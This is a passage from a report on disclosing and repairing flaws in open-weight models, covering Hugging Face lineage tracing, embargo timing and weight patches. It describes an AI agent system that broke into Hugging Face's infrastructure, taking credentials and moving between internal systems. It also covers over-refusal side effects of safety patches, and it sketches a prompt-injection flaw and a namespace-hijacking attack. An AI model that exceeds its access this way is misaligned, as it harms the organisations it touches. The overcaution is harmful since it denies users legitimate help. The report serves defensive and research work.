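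The drafters modeled SAFE on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports of mistakes and near misses. Pilots who report to it get some protection from penalties. SAFE offers companies no such legal protection, even though a report could give an opponent in court a detailed account of what went wrong. Julien Soriano, a security executive at NVIDIA, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share, but willingness is easier to express before anyone has had to file a damaging report. Channel Dive noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belongs to the alliance.

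The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a current request for comments in early September. SAFE was then a plan, with no record of handling reports.

SAFE's processes would cover open and proprietary systems equally, but its reporting duties suit organizations that keep records. Justin Boitano of NVIDIA likens the software that lets a model use tools to an aircraft's flight recorder. A hobbyist running a derivative model on a laptop may keep no records and has no reason to join. A flaw found in testing, before it caused an incident or near miss, might not be reportable. For open models, SAFE's plan to publish reusable tests and detection rules may be more useful than its reporting duties, because anyone with a copy of a model could run them.

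### A report on a model with 400 derivatives

Suppose a researcher finds that placing a certain kind of text in a document makes a small open model ignore its operator's instructions. The developer released the model for others to build on, with a two-paragraph model card, and it has 400 known derivatives.

The researcher runs the model on 200 documents with the text and 200 without it. The model ignores its instructions in 60 of the first set and 2 of the second, so the text clearly has an effect. The researcher then tests the 20 most downloaded derivatives. Fourteen have the flaw, and the other six never fail in 200 attempts each. Their true failure rates could still be as high as about 1.5% (at 95% confidence), so the report should list them as "flaw not found", not "safe". It should also give each file's hash and describe the chat template, settings and guard model used in the tests.

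If the researcher tells all 400 owners in confidence, at least one will almost certainly leak the flaw. The chance is 98%, assuming the 1% chance of a leak per organization used earlier for Akrites. If the researcher tells only the developer, CERT/CC, the hosting site, one other developer whose model has the flaw, and the owners of the 14 derivatives, the chance of a leak is about 17%.

Open weights also let a coordinator download the remaining 380 derivatives and test them without alerting anybody. Testing each on 200 documents would require 76,000 answers from small models, which is a manageable computing job. Finding the derivatives and working out how to reach their owners is harder.

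There is no settled waiting period for such a flaw. The private list for Linux distributions allows at most 14 days. Researchers who got ChatGPT to reproduce parts of its training data gave OpenAI 90 days, as Cattell and colleagues note, but OpenAI could change the hosted model for everyone at once. For this flaw, a reasonable schedule might be:

| Day | Who hears | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
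| 0 | The developer and CERT/CC | The full report and test documents |
| 7 | The hosting site and the other affected developer | The same |
| 14 | Owners of the 14 affected derivatives | The symptom, a workaround and a private test |
| 30 | Everyone | A public advisory without the triggering text |

Thirty days is enough time to test the derivatives and write good advice. The researcher could wait up to 90 days if the developer committed to a date for corrected weights, but should publish the advisory at once if attacks began. If the developer never replied, the researcher would still publish after 30 days.

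The advisory should name the affected versions, give the failure rates and label every derivative "affected", "flaw not found" or "untested". It should tell operators not to let the model act on strangers' documents without a person's approval. Owners who want to check their own versions could ask CERT/CC to run the test.

### The embargo dilemma

Embargoes are set in the expectation of a patch, but Lohn and Hoffman (2022), in *Securing AI*, argue that patches for machine-learning systems are often only partial, so disclosures should emphasize ways to limit the harm. The problem is worse with open weights, because a derivative doesn't get the patch unless its owner rebuilds it. If the developer in the example released corrected weights on day 60 and the owners of 40 derivatives rebuilt their models, the other 360 would remain unrepaired. Some of those might not have had the flaw, but for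 the rest, it would make little difference whether disclosure came on day 90 or day 400.

People who favor publishing everything can argue that secrecy then mainly keeps users ignorant. A clinic can switch models, or stop giving a flawed model documents from strangers, only if someone tells it about the flaw. Attackers can experiment on a downloaded copy indefinitely without anyone noticing. AI tools may also help them find the same flaw independently, as Jeremy Stanley suspected about software flaws.

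The case for restricting details is that the clinic needs to know the symptom and the workaround, but not the exact text that triggers the flaw. One participant in the mailing-list thread where Coopersmith answered Stanley made a similar distinction. He or she called it "careless" to push reports into public view, but accepted that people could work on a change in the open if they left out sensitive details. Attackers can also use the details for as long as some copies remain unpatched, which for Log4j has been years.

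Supporters of full publication can reply that a vague advisory is hard to check and easy for a developer to dismiss, and that outside researchers need examples to build a better defense. Even a vague advisory tells attackers which model to examine. A coordinator that tests models on request partly answers this objection, because owners can get a test result without seeing the examples, but this doesn't help researchers the coordinator doesn't trust.

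The better choice depends on who could use the details to protect themselves. In the document example, the people running the model are the potential victims, so the advisory should reach as many of them as possible. The details can follow once most active operators have had time to add a workaround. There is little reason to withhold the details from defenders if attackers already have them.

A jailbreak that gets a model to help with a weapon is different, because the person running the model would be the one misusing it. Publishing the prompt doesn't protect any user from that person. Developers of other models and of guard models need to see the prompt, and a coordinator can send it to them privately. The public should still learn that the safeguard fails and how often, since hosting sites and companies need to know this when they decide whether to offer the model. The prompt could stay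 private indefinitely, with someone other than the developer reviewing that decision at set dates so that the developer can't use secrecy to avoid embarrassment. The coordinator would also have to keep the test documents and answer requests for as long as people kept using the old weights.

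## Hugging Face: finding and warning the copies of a model

A coordinator that wants to warn the owners of 400 derivatives first has to find them, mostly by searching Hugging Face. *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) reports that more than 18 million people and 200,000 companies use the site. It is the closest thing open models have to a distribution like Debian, because it gives thousands of developers one archive and one download tool. Unlike Debian, whose maintainers choose and build each package themselves, Hugging Face stores what its users upload and leaves the upkeep to them.

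### What the hub records

Each model on the hub has its own repository, a folder whose changes Hugging Face tracks with Git. Every saved change, or commit, gets its own identifier, called a hash. A user can request one exact commit, which never changes, or request the model by name and get the newest files. By default, Hugging Face's download library checks for newer files whenever a program loads a model by name while online. This gives developers a limited way to distribute updates. If a developer corrects the chat template in the original repository, people who load the model from there get the correction the next time they start their program.

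New weights usually don't reach users this way. By convention, a repository holds one checkpoint (a saved set of weights), and Hugging Face's *Models Frequently Asked Questions* tells uploaders to put a checkpoint trained on different data in a new repository. A program that loads a model by its old name will therefore keep getting the old weights.

The owner can add a `new_version` line to the old model's card, and Hugging Face then displays a banner on the old page with a link to the replacement. This is a simple form of deprecation, but nobody sees the banner when a server downloads the file automatically. The owner also has to accept the change if someone else proposes it. A Hugging Face employee, posting as victor in *Point to newer version*, prepared the change for a DeepSeek model, and DeepSeek had still not accepted it in December 2024.

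Uploaders record a model's lineage by naming its parent or parents in a field called `base_model`. Hugging Face then infers whether the model is a fine-tune, a merge, a quantized copy, or an adapter (a small file of extra weights that users load alongside the original), and the uploader can correct the result. Visitors can list all the models derived from a given one. Since May 2026, they have also been able to list every model on the site with one type of relationship, such as all the quantized copies (Hugging Face, 2026).

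A steward could search for every model whose `base_model` field lists the flawed model as its parent, then for every model whose field lists one of those, and have a first list within minutes. Debian's volunteers had to compile their list of embedded copies by hand. But uploaders on Hugging Face can leave the field blank or enter the wrong parent.

Reaching the owners is harder than listing them. Anyone can open a discussion or propose a change on a model's page, as victor did, but both are public, so a coordinator can't use them during an embargo. Hugging Face has an email address for each account and could write to the owners privately, which is a good reason to tell it about a flaw early.

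### Scans, gates and removals

Hugging Face scans files for malware and for passwords uploaded by mistake. It also checks pickle files, which can run code when opened. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that the site lists the outside functions each pickle file would call, so a visitor may notice that a file supposed to contain only numbers would run system commands. The security companies JFrog and Protect AI supply further scanners, and VirusTotal (2025) added its own results in October 2025.

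Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that by April 2025 the company had scanned about 4.5 million model versions and flagged unsafe or suspicious content in some 51,700 models. Many of those are probably harmless. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* warns that some models marked dangerous on Hugging Face are not malicious, and that some malicious ones are not marked. Both companies sell scanning products, so they have a reason to stress the danger and the weaknesses of simpler tools. These scanners look for harmful code, so a file can pass every scan and still contain a backdoor trained into the weights, which consists only of numbers.

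An owner can also gate a model, requiring users to log in, share their email address and accept conditions before downloading it. The Swiss model *Apertus 1.5* (2026) has a gate that records each user's agreement to an acceptable-use policy. The record of who passed the gate is the closest thing a steward has to the customer list that Log4j's maintainers lacked. But it covers only people who downloaded from the official page, and Apertus's Apache 2.0 license lets any of them republish the weights without a gate.

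Owners can delete their models, and Hugging Face can block those that break its rules. In 2022 it stopped downloads of GPT-4chan, which its maker had trained on posts from an abusive forum. Removing a model leaves its derivatives in place, but their `base_model` fields then point to a missing page.

### Tracing a model whose maker names no parent

Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a derivative's weights closely match its parent's. Models trained separately start from different random numbers, and their weights match no better than chance. Comparing weights can therefore reveal an undeclared parent. Someone hiding the connection can defeat a simple comparison by reordering the model's internal units, which doesn't change its answers. More careful tests account for the reordering.

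Similarity alone doesn't show which of two models came first. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) addresses this by checking whether changes in a model's knowledge are consistent with changes in its weights. The tests covered image models and derivatives of Llama and Qwen, and compared models with their parents, grandparents, great-grandparents and unrelated models.

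A second method needs only the models' answers. The tester gives two models the same prompts, counts how often they choose the same next word, and compares that rate with the rate for unrelated models. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) reports tests of this method on more than 600 models with 30 million to 4 billion parameters. The method found 80% to 90% of the true derivatives, and 90% to 95% of the models it identified as derivatives were correctly identified.

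The second figure would probably be lower in a search of the whole hub, where nearly every model is unrelated to the flawed one. Suppose a steward checks the roughly 44,000 models that account for almost all downloads, and 400 of them are derivatives of the flawed model. A test that catches 85% of derivatives would find 340 of them. If it wrongly flags 1% of the other 43,600 models, it would add 436 false matches, which would make up more than half of the steward's list.

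False matches matter less to a steward than to someone enforcing a license, who can do real harm by falsely accusing a developer of copying. A steward who has a test for the flaw can run it on all 776 models and discard those that pass. The 60 derivatives that the search missed are a greater worry.

Rebuilding a whole family tree is more demanding. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) assumes that every model in the family is available and that each has exactly one parent. But on the hub, owners delete models or keep intermediate versions private, and a merged model has at least two parents. The method would be easiest to apply inside a company that has kept every version of its models.

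### What derivatives lose

Even when an uploader names the parent, other information gets lost. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined the metadata and model cards of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Licenses tended to become more permissive from parent to child, often in violation of the parent's terms. Model cards became shorter and relied more on templates and automatically generated text.

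Some developers forbid certain uses of their models, but the restriction stays visible only if each person who makes a derivative restates it. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (2026), an audit of 2,142,823 repositories, found that evidence of these restrictions had a half-life of 1.31 steps, which means about 59% of it survives one step from the original model, 35% survives two and 20% survives three. The merged medical model behind the clinic app in the earlier example is two steps from the original, so a user would have roughly a one-in-three chance of seeing the restriction. More than seven generations down, the available information was insufficient for at least 80% of the models.

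The half-life fits the average loss well (R² = 0.98), but individual families may differ. It also measures restrictions on use, and an uploader who drops one may still name the parent, so a steward could find more derivatives than these figures suggest.

The loss happens because each uploader must copy the information by hand, and the hub could do much of this automatically. If a developer marked a model as flawed, Hugging Face could show a warning on the page of every declared descendant until its owner reported a fix or a clean test. Some of these warnings would be false alarms, as with Debian's script for embedded code, so they should say "may be affected". Software could look for conflicting licenses in the same way. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) describes patterns to check for, such as a parent whose license forbids sharing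 modified versions and a child with a different license. It also proposes filling in missing metadata by fingerprinting models.

Many popular models come with little safety information to pass on. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 11, 2026.

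| What they looked for | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| An explicit license | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific information | 376 | 75.2% |
| An acceptable-use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

Chae and colleagues measured safety information by searching the cards for keywords based on a US government list of AI risks. Information security came up in 288 cards and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers in 256. A keyword count can overstate how much safety information a card contains, since a sentence saying that the model "may generate harmful content" counts even if it gives no test results. The share of cards that would help someone judge a flaw is probably well below 75%.

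More popular models did not have better documentation. The number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in the keyword counts, whereas the developer's identity mattered a great deal. Meta's and Google's model cards tended to contain many of the keywords, while Qwen's tended to contain few. A steward could therefore improve many cards at once by persuading a few large developers to change their templates.

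Chae and colleagues also doubt that most use policies are enforceable. About 61% of the models had permissive licenses such as Apache 2.0, which grants broad rights to use and change the work and leaves little room for a separate list of forbidden uses. Qwen's models made up 19.2% of the sample, and their cards contained no reference to Alibaba's usage policy. A gate that records agreement, like the one on Apertus, gives users notice of the policy but doesn't resolve its conflict with the license.

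Some people make derivatives to remove the original model's restrictions. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, counted 8,608 repositories of models with deliberately disabled safeguards, a number that has probably risen since as the hub has grown. The 20 modified models tested complied with 80% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. The owners of these models won't install a repair that restores refusals, but they may well want a corrected template or a warning about a backdoor, since those faults affect them too.

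### Names that change hands

Programs usually identify a model by its owner's account name and the model's name. If the owner deletes the account, somebody else may be able to register the account name. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks demonstrated this in *Model Namespace Reuse* (2025). They found models in Google's and Microsoft's cloud catalogues whose original Hugging Face accounts no longer existed. They registered those account names and uploaded files with hidden code under the old model names. When the cloud services loaded the models, the researchers gained access to the machines running them. Google responded by scanning its catalogue daily for models with missing owners.

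Developers can protect themselves by specifying the commit as well as the name, because a new owner can't produce different files with the old commit hash. A package URL, or purl, puts this information in a standard form that many software inventories already use. The purl for a hypothetical medical model would be `pkg:huggingface/example-health/notes-8b@` followed by its commit hash. An advisory that listed purls would let a company automatically search its inventory for affected models, which names alone don't reliably allow. An identical file on another account has a different purl, so the advisory should list file hashes too.

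### The break-in of July 2026

Users also have to trust the hub itself. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an AI agent system broke into part of the company's infrastructure in July 2026. A malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes uploads to run code on one of the company's machines. From there, the agents collected passwords and access keys and moved into several internal systems over a weekend.

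Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). The agents took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed (Fortune, 2026). They also obtained permission to change a few of Hugging Face's code repositories, but the company found no unauthorized changes in what it shipped (Dubach, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*).

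Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models, and it checked that its published software was clean. But the episode exposed a weakness in checking downloads against the hub. If an intruder with enough access replaced a popular model's file, the site would display the new file's hash, and a new user's download would match it. Only people with a record of the earlier hash would notice the change.

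A signature can supply that independent record. In April 2025 OpenSSF released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models. The tool hashes every file in a model and signs the list of hashes. Developers can sign with Sigstore, a service that ties the signature to an identity, such as a company account, and enters it in a public log that Hugging Face doesn't control. A user then recomputes the hashes and checks the signature, and the check fails if even one weight has changed.

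A valid signature shows who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since, but not how the model behaves. A developer can sign a model that gives dangerous medical advice. Jia Tan, who had the right to publish releases of xz, signed the backdoored versions. The original signature also stops matching once a volunteer compresses or fine-tunes the model. The volunteer would need to sign the new files along with a statement naming the exact version they came from. If every uploader did this, a steward could follow the chain of statements without comparing weights.

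| Check | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Purl with a commit hash | Which version of which repository someone used | Whether copies exist under other names |
| File hash | Whether two files are identical | Whether a different file is a derivative |
| Signature | Who signed the files, and that they are unchanged | Whether the model is safe |
| Malware scan | Whether a file contains code the scanner recognizes as harmful | Whether the weights contain a backdoor |

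Since June 2026, Hugging Face has also let developers publish models automatically from GitHub, GitLab and similar services without storing a permanent access key there (Hugging Face). Someone who breaks into the build system then has no long-lived key to steal, although anyone who controls the build can still publish a bad file.

### Dependence on one company

Hugging Face doesn't have every copy of a model. Alibaba runs its own hub, ModelScope, the program Ollama downloads models from a separate library that uses its own model names, and people also exchange weights directly. A banner or warning on Hugging Face reaches none of these users unless the other sites repeat it, and no common register lists which files are on which site. A list of hashes would help the sites find exact copies, though each would still have to search for derivatives.

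NVIDIA agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face, the main model hub, for $12.93 billion. Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, promised to keep the site open to models from every developer and said that NVIDIA's engineers could help improve its reliability and safety. The US Justice Department has asked whether the purchase would give NVIDIA control of a basic distribution point for AI and a way to hurt its rivals, according to Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026). In early December, the companies still expected to complete the deal in the first half of 2027 if regulators approved it (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*, 2026).

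The deal has advantages and drawbacks for stewardship. NVIDIA could easily afford the staff to trace derivatives and write to their owners. But it has published more than 500 models on the site, so it would be deciding how prominently to display warnings about its own models and its competitors'. Its promises about openness and choice of hardware don't resolve that conflict of interest.

A steward can reduce its dependence on the hub by keeping its own copy of the lineage records. The `base_model` fields are public, and the two large studies each used data on around two million models. A foundation could save the records every week, add results from fingerprinting, and continue to publish them if Hugging Face changed its policies. It would still need the company's help to contact owners privately or put a banner on a page.

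### Canonical and Red Hat

Some companies offer a small selection of models and take more responsibility for each one. Canonical, which publishes the Linux distribution Ubuntu, introduced "inference snaps" in October 2025, starting with versions of Qwen and DeepSeek models. A snap is a package that contains a program and most of what it needs to run. An inference snap installs a model with software suited to the user's processor. Snaps check for updates several times a day and install them automatically, although users can postpone an update or return to the previous version. Canonical could use these updates to correct a template, repair the program that runs the model, or replace the weights.

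Red Hat, a business software company owned by IBM, included IBM's Granite models in a 2024 product called RHEL AI. It offered customers technical support for these models and legal protection against some copyright claims. Since 2025 Red Hat has also published "validated" versions of other developers' models on Hugging Face. It compresses many of them and tests their speed and accuracy on particular hardware. By validating a model, Red Hat indicates that it should run well with Red Hat's software, not that Red Hat will repair the model's behavior.

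Both companies sell ten years or more of security updates for their operating systems. Neither appears to promise to repair a model's weights for a fixed number of years. A customer who keeps the same model for a decade can therefore expect the software around it to receive fixes for longer than the model does.

The difference reflects what the companies can repair. They have the source code of the programs that run the models, and their engineers can backport fixes as Debian's do. For Granite, Red Hat can ask IBM, which has the training data, to produce corrected weights. If a customer finds a flaw in Qwen's weights, Canonical and Red Hat can add a filter, fine-tune the model themselves, or wait for Alibaba to fix it.

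## Repairing a model and its derivatives: new weights, transferred patches and outside filters

A customer who finds a flaw in Qwen's weights can wait for Alibaba to fix it, but most other ways to repair an open-weight model don't need the developer's help. Repair methods differ in what they can fix, who can apply them and how easily someone can undo them.

| Repair | What it can fix | Who can apply it | How it comes undone |
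|---|---|---|---|
| New checkpoint | Any flaw the developer can train out | The developer makes it, and each user has to switch to it | Users stay on the old weights or go back to them |
| Adapter, a small add-on set of weights | Unwanted behavior in one model, and sometimes in its fine-tunes | Anyone running a compatible model | The operator stops loading it |
| Weight difference added to a derivative | Flaws the derivative inherited, or safety training it lost | Anyone with the derivative's full weights | Someone subtracts it or trains the model further |
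| Corrected chat template | Wrong markers and default settings | Anyone who can edit a text file | Someone restores the old file |
| Guard model | Requests and answers of the kinds it can recognize | The operator | The operator switches it off |
| Output filter | Particular words, names or patterns in answers | The operator | The operator switches it off |

A new checkpoint can fix the most, because the developer has the original training data, but it also creates the most work for everyone downstream. The clinic has to test its app again, and the owner of each derivative has to repeat the fine-tuning, merging or compression on the new weights. The other repairs are meant to avoid some of that work.

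### Template fixes and Unsloth

Unsloth, a small company that makes software for fine-tuning open models, has corrected the settings of many new releases, often within days. When Microsoft put its Phi-4 model on Hugging Face in January 2025, Unsloth found that the settings specified the wrong end-of-answer marker. The chat template also started a new assistant reply when the program hadn't requested one. Unsloth published corrected copies, and Microsoft then adopted the fixes in its own repository. People who loaded the official model by name got the fixes that way, but people with a converted copy had to download a new one.

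Other faults were in the programs that run or train models. In March 2024 Unsloth reported eight bugs affecting Google's Gemma models. In one, some programs stored each word's position so imprecisely that neighboring words late in a long text could get the same position. In October 2024 Unsloth publicized an error in widely used training code, which miscalculated the average when users split a large batch of examples into smaller ones. Hugging Face soon corrected its library, but the correction did not change models people had already trained with the faulty code.

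Volunteers do similar work without formal coordination. Lee and colleagues found that members of r/LocalLLaMA sometimes couldn't open older model files with new versions of the programs that run them. Members pressed for a single stable file format, GGUF, and one of them made a more stable fork of a popular program, llama.cpp. People often published compressed copies without measuring how much accuracy the copies had lost, so others pooled their own measurements of the 8-, 6-, 5- and 4-bit versions.

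This works well for popular models, because thousands of people notice when the answers look wrong. A medical derivative with a few hundred downloads may have nobody checking it. Unsloth's corrected copies also help advertise its fine-tuning software, which gives it a reason to focus on the releases that get the most attention.

### Raffel's call for models that people can patch

In December 2021 the machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel proposed that people should be able to patch model weights as they patch software. His essay *A Call to Build Models Like We Build Open-Source Software* complained that developers rarely improved a model after releasing it, so users kept it until something better replaced it. Raffel wanted outsiders to be able to propose small changes. Maintainers would test these, merge them with other people's, and number each new version to show whether it was compatible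 with the last.

Some of the tools now exist. In 2023 Raffel and colleagues released Git-Theta, an extension to Git that stores only the groups of weights that changed in each version, rather than the whole model. It can also merge two people's changes. Merging has since become common on Hugging Face, although people mostly use it to make new derivatives.

The leading open-weight developers have not adopted Raffel's approach. They publish complete new models, and outsiders' improvements go into separate derivatives instead of a shared official version. One difficulty is that maintainers can't tell what a change to the weights does by reading it, as they can with a software patch. They would have to test each contribution extensively, and it might still contain a backdoor. But people can still share a change to the weights as a separate file and apply it to other models.

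### The arithmetic of a transferred patch

A model's weights are a long list of numbers, so it is possible to subtract one version from another. If a developer repairs the base model, the patch *p* is the difference:

*p* = repaired base − original base

The owner of a derivative then adds the patch to it:

repaired derivative = derivative + λ*p*

λ (lambda) sets the strength of the patch, and λ = 1 applies the full change. The method assumes that fine-tuning has left enough of the parent model intact for the same change to have a similar effect.

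A toy model with two weights shows when this works. The model represents each request as two numbers, multiplies each number by the matching weight, adds the results to get a score, and refuses the request if the score is above 2. One harmful request has the numbers (1, −1). The base model's weights are (2, 1), so the score is 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1, and the model answers when it should refuse. The developer changes the weights to (3, 0), which raises the score to 3, so the model now refuses. The patch is the change in weights, (3, 0) − (2, 1) = (1, −1).

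| Model | Weights before | Score before | Weights after, λ = 1 | Score after | Refuses now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (2, 1) | 1 | (3, 0) | 3 | Yes |
| Derivative A | (2, 1.5) | 0.5 | (3, 0.5) | 2.5 | Yes |
| Derivative B | (1, 2) | −1 | (2, 1) | 1 | No |

The patch adds 2 to every model's score on this request. That is enough to repair A but not B, which has drifted too far from the base.

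Setting λ to 2 would repair B by raising its score to 3, but a stronger patch also affects harmless requests more. Suppose a harmless request somewhat resembles the harmful one and has the numbers (0.5, −0.5). Derivative A scores 0.25 on it without the patch, 1.25 with λ = 1, and 2.25 with λ = 2, so with λ = 2 it refuses a request it should answer. With λ = 1.6, both derivatives would handle both requests correctly, but their owners could only discover this by testing.

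### When the sum doesn't work

The addition is only defined if the patch and the derivative have the same number of weights in the same arrangement. A patch for a model with 32 layers, for example, contains no changes for the 33rd layer of another. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) suggests workarounds such as removing layers from the larger model or repeating the last layer of the smaller one until they match. Both change the model before the repair starts, so the owner would have to test it again.

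Two models can also have the same shape and still be incompatible. If developers trained them separately, the weight in a given position may have a completely different function in each, so the sum can be computed but is meaningless. A steward therefore needs to know a derivative's lineage as well as its shape.

Merged models need a weaker patch. If a hobbyist averaged the flawed model equally with another, λ should be 0.5, because adding half the patch to the merge gives the same weights as repairing the flawed parent and merging again. More complicated merging methods don't have such a simple rule.

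A patch can be lost in a compressed copy because the copy rounds the weights. Suppose a 4-bit copy can store only values 0.1 apart, so it stores a weight of 0.32 as 0.3. A patch that adds 0.02 should raise the weight to 0.34, but the copy also stores that as 0.3, and the repair to that weight is lost. It is safer to patch the full-precision model and compress it again. Casper and colleagues list compression among the changes known to have weakened safeguards, so the rebuilt copy also needs its own test.

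If the owner published only the compressed file, the operator can instead keep the patch as a higher-precision adapter and run it alongside the compressed model. The operator can also use a learned prefix, a short sequence of numbers that the software places before every request. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) trained such prefixes for 4-bit versions of Gemma, Llama and Mistral models. The prefixes reduced successful attacks to about the level of a safer reference model.

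### Moving updates between versions of a model

Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) experimented mainly with Llama 3.0 and 3.1 in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*. They took the difference in weights between the 8-billion-parameter base Llama 3.1 and the version Meta had trained to follow instructions, and added it to the base Llama 3.0. They called this backporting, after the software practice.

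Without any further training, the older model's score on a test of following instructions rose from 34.5% to 76.6%, matching Meta's own instruction-trained Llama 3.0. On a set of difficult math problems, it rose from 17.3% to 44.7%, compared with 28.8% for Meta's version. Transfer also worked in the other direction, where an update that taught Llama 3.0 Turkish raised the newer model's score on a Turkish knowledge test from 27.7% to 43.2%. The same approach gave no benefit in Sinhala, which the newer model already handled better.

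The two models have to be closely related. The team also took versions of OLMo 2 from five points in its training, fine-tuned each on math, and added the resulting weight changes to the other versions. The final version scored 65.5% on school math problems before fine-tuning. Adding the changes from the version just before it raised the score to 77.1%, slightly better than fine-tuning it directly. Adding the changes from the earliest version cut the score to 19.6%. Because all five versions have the same shape, an owner could have added the harmful patch without seeing any error.

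*Thinking at the Right Size* (2026) looks for such a warning sign. It compares how training changed a base model with how the same training changed each variant, using a measure that is 1 when the two changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Transfer was reliable for the Qwen and Olmo variants that scored 0.73 to 0.75, partly reliable for those that scored 0.57 to 0.64, and unreliable for Llama, which scored 0.30.

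Lin and colleagues had good results with Llama, so the model family alone doesn't predict whether a transfer will work. Calculating the measure also requires training each variant separately, which is the work a transferred patch is supposed to save.

### Restoring safety that fine-tuning has removed

These experiments mostly transferred skills. For a steward, a more useful test is whether a patch can restore safety training that a derivative has lost. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four chat models of about three to eight billion parameters on harmless material such as math, code and legal text. In 15 of 16 combinations of model and material, the model afterward refused fewer harmful requests. The losses were hard to predict. Training on code reduced the refusal rate by 0.3 percentage points in a Qwen model and by 64.5 points in a Llama model.

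Seth and colleagues then added a safety patch, which is the difference between the original chat model and a copy with extra safety training. They also repeated the fine-tuning with a method that protects the safety training. The table shows the average share of harmful requests refused.

| Model and subject | Original | After fine-tuning | With the patch added | Fine-tuning repeated with protection |
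|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, math | 80.3% | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, law | 80.3% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 93.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 80.3% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, code | 78.1% | 13.6% | 68.0% | 89.0% |

On the 8B model the patch added about 20 points each time, much as the toy patch always adds 2, so the result depended on how far the model had drifted. The patch took seconds to apply. Repeating the fine-tuning took hours but gave better results in the three harder cases. It also requires the fine-tuning data, which the medical supplier has and a steward usually doesn't. It would make sense for active owners to repeat the fine-tuning and for the steward to patch models whose owners have lost interest.

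A model's general refusal rate can hide problems that matter to a particular user. In another test, Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%, but it no longer refused any requests to break fair-lending rules, and 95.8% of its answers justified decisions by traits such as sex or religion. After a repair, the general refusal rate rose to 93.5%, higher than before the fine-tuning, but 91.7% of answers still justified decisions by such traits. A steward running only general tests would have marked this model as repaired.

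The researchers had fine-tuned these models themselves. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, instead used derivatives that other people had put on Hugging Face, which is closer to a steward's situation. They looked for a direction, a pattern in the model's internal numbers that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. They used the direction to calculate a small adapter for the base model, then added the same adapter to each derivative. Finding the direction took one or two minutes on a single older graphics processor.

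The main tests covered two families of small models, based on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B. The Llama derivatives were on average 4.9 points less safe than the official chat model, and the adapter improved their safety by about 8.5 points, with little effect on general ability or on harmless requests. The 4.9-point gap overstates how much fine-tuning reduced safety, because the group included Meta's raw model, which never had the chat model's safety training. Without the raw model, the average gap was about 3.1 points.

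The Qwen derivatives came from the same site and were tested in the same way, but they needed nearly the opposite repair. They were about as safe as the original on average but scored 20.1 points worse on answering harmless requests. An adapter that encourages refusal is a poor remedy for a model that already refuses too much, and Han and Takahashi found that safety gains in this family came with larger losses elsewhere.

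### Fitting the patch to each derivative

Several methods try to adjust the repair to the individual model. *SafeGene* (2026) reuses one adapter across a family of models with compatible architectures, changing only its strength in each layer to suit each model. *HyperSafe* (2026) trains a separate network to generate an add-on for a fine-tuned model based on how that model reacts to sample inputs. In tests on derivatives of Qwen2 7B and Llama 3 8B, the rate of harmful responses fell from 19–31% to below 1%, and accuracy on the models' own tasks stayed within 1% on average.

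*LSSF* (2026) improves the patch itself. Making a safe model unsafe is easier than the reverse, so the method trains an unsafe copy of the safe model and subtracts the copy's weights from the original's. The unsafe training also makes the copy worse at ordinary tasks, and the difference includes that change, so the method extracts only the part connected with safety before adding it to a derivative.

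*Safety at One Shot* (2026) briefly trains each fine-tuned model on a single safety example instead of transferring a patch. Fine-tuning on database queries had weakened the safety of Llama 2 7B Chat and GPT-4.1. The extra training cut the rate of successful attacks on both models to zero without lowering their scores on the database task or on general tests.

These numbers are impressive, but the inventors of a method usually choose the models and attacks they test it on. When Seth and colleagues tested many published methods under the same conditions, several protective fine-tuning methods did barely better than ordinary fine-tuning and failed to carry over to other model families. A steward should expect worse results on derivatives made by others than the papers report.

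### Side effects and repeated patches

A repair can also make a model refuse harmless requests that resemble the harmful one. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) measured this in *PatchBench* for four methods that adjust a model's internal numbers while it runs. For each harmful request that a model had answered, they wrote 19 harmful variations and ten harmless requests, five with the same structure as the original and five that reused its alarming words.

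After repair with the bluntest method, a Gemma model refused 87.1% of harmful requests, up from 18.2%, but it answered only 28.4% of the harmless requests that resembled them, down from 98.8%. At a clinic, a model repaired this way might refuse to discuss how to treat a poisoning. A more selective method, tested on Llama 3.1 8B, lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by only 0.07 points, but the share of similar harmless requests it answered fell from 97.1% to 70.8%. Someone who checked only the general test would have missed this side effect.

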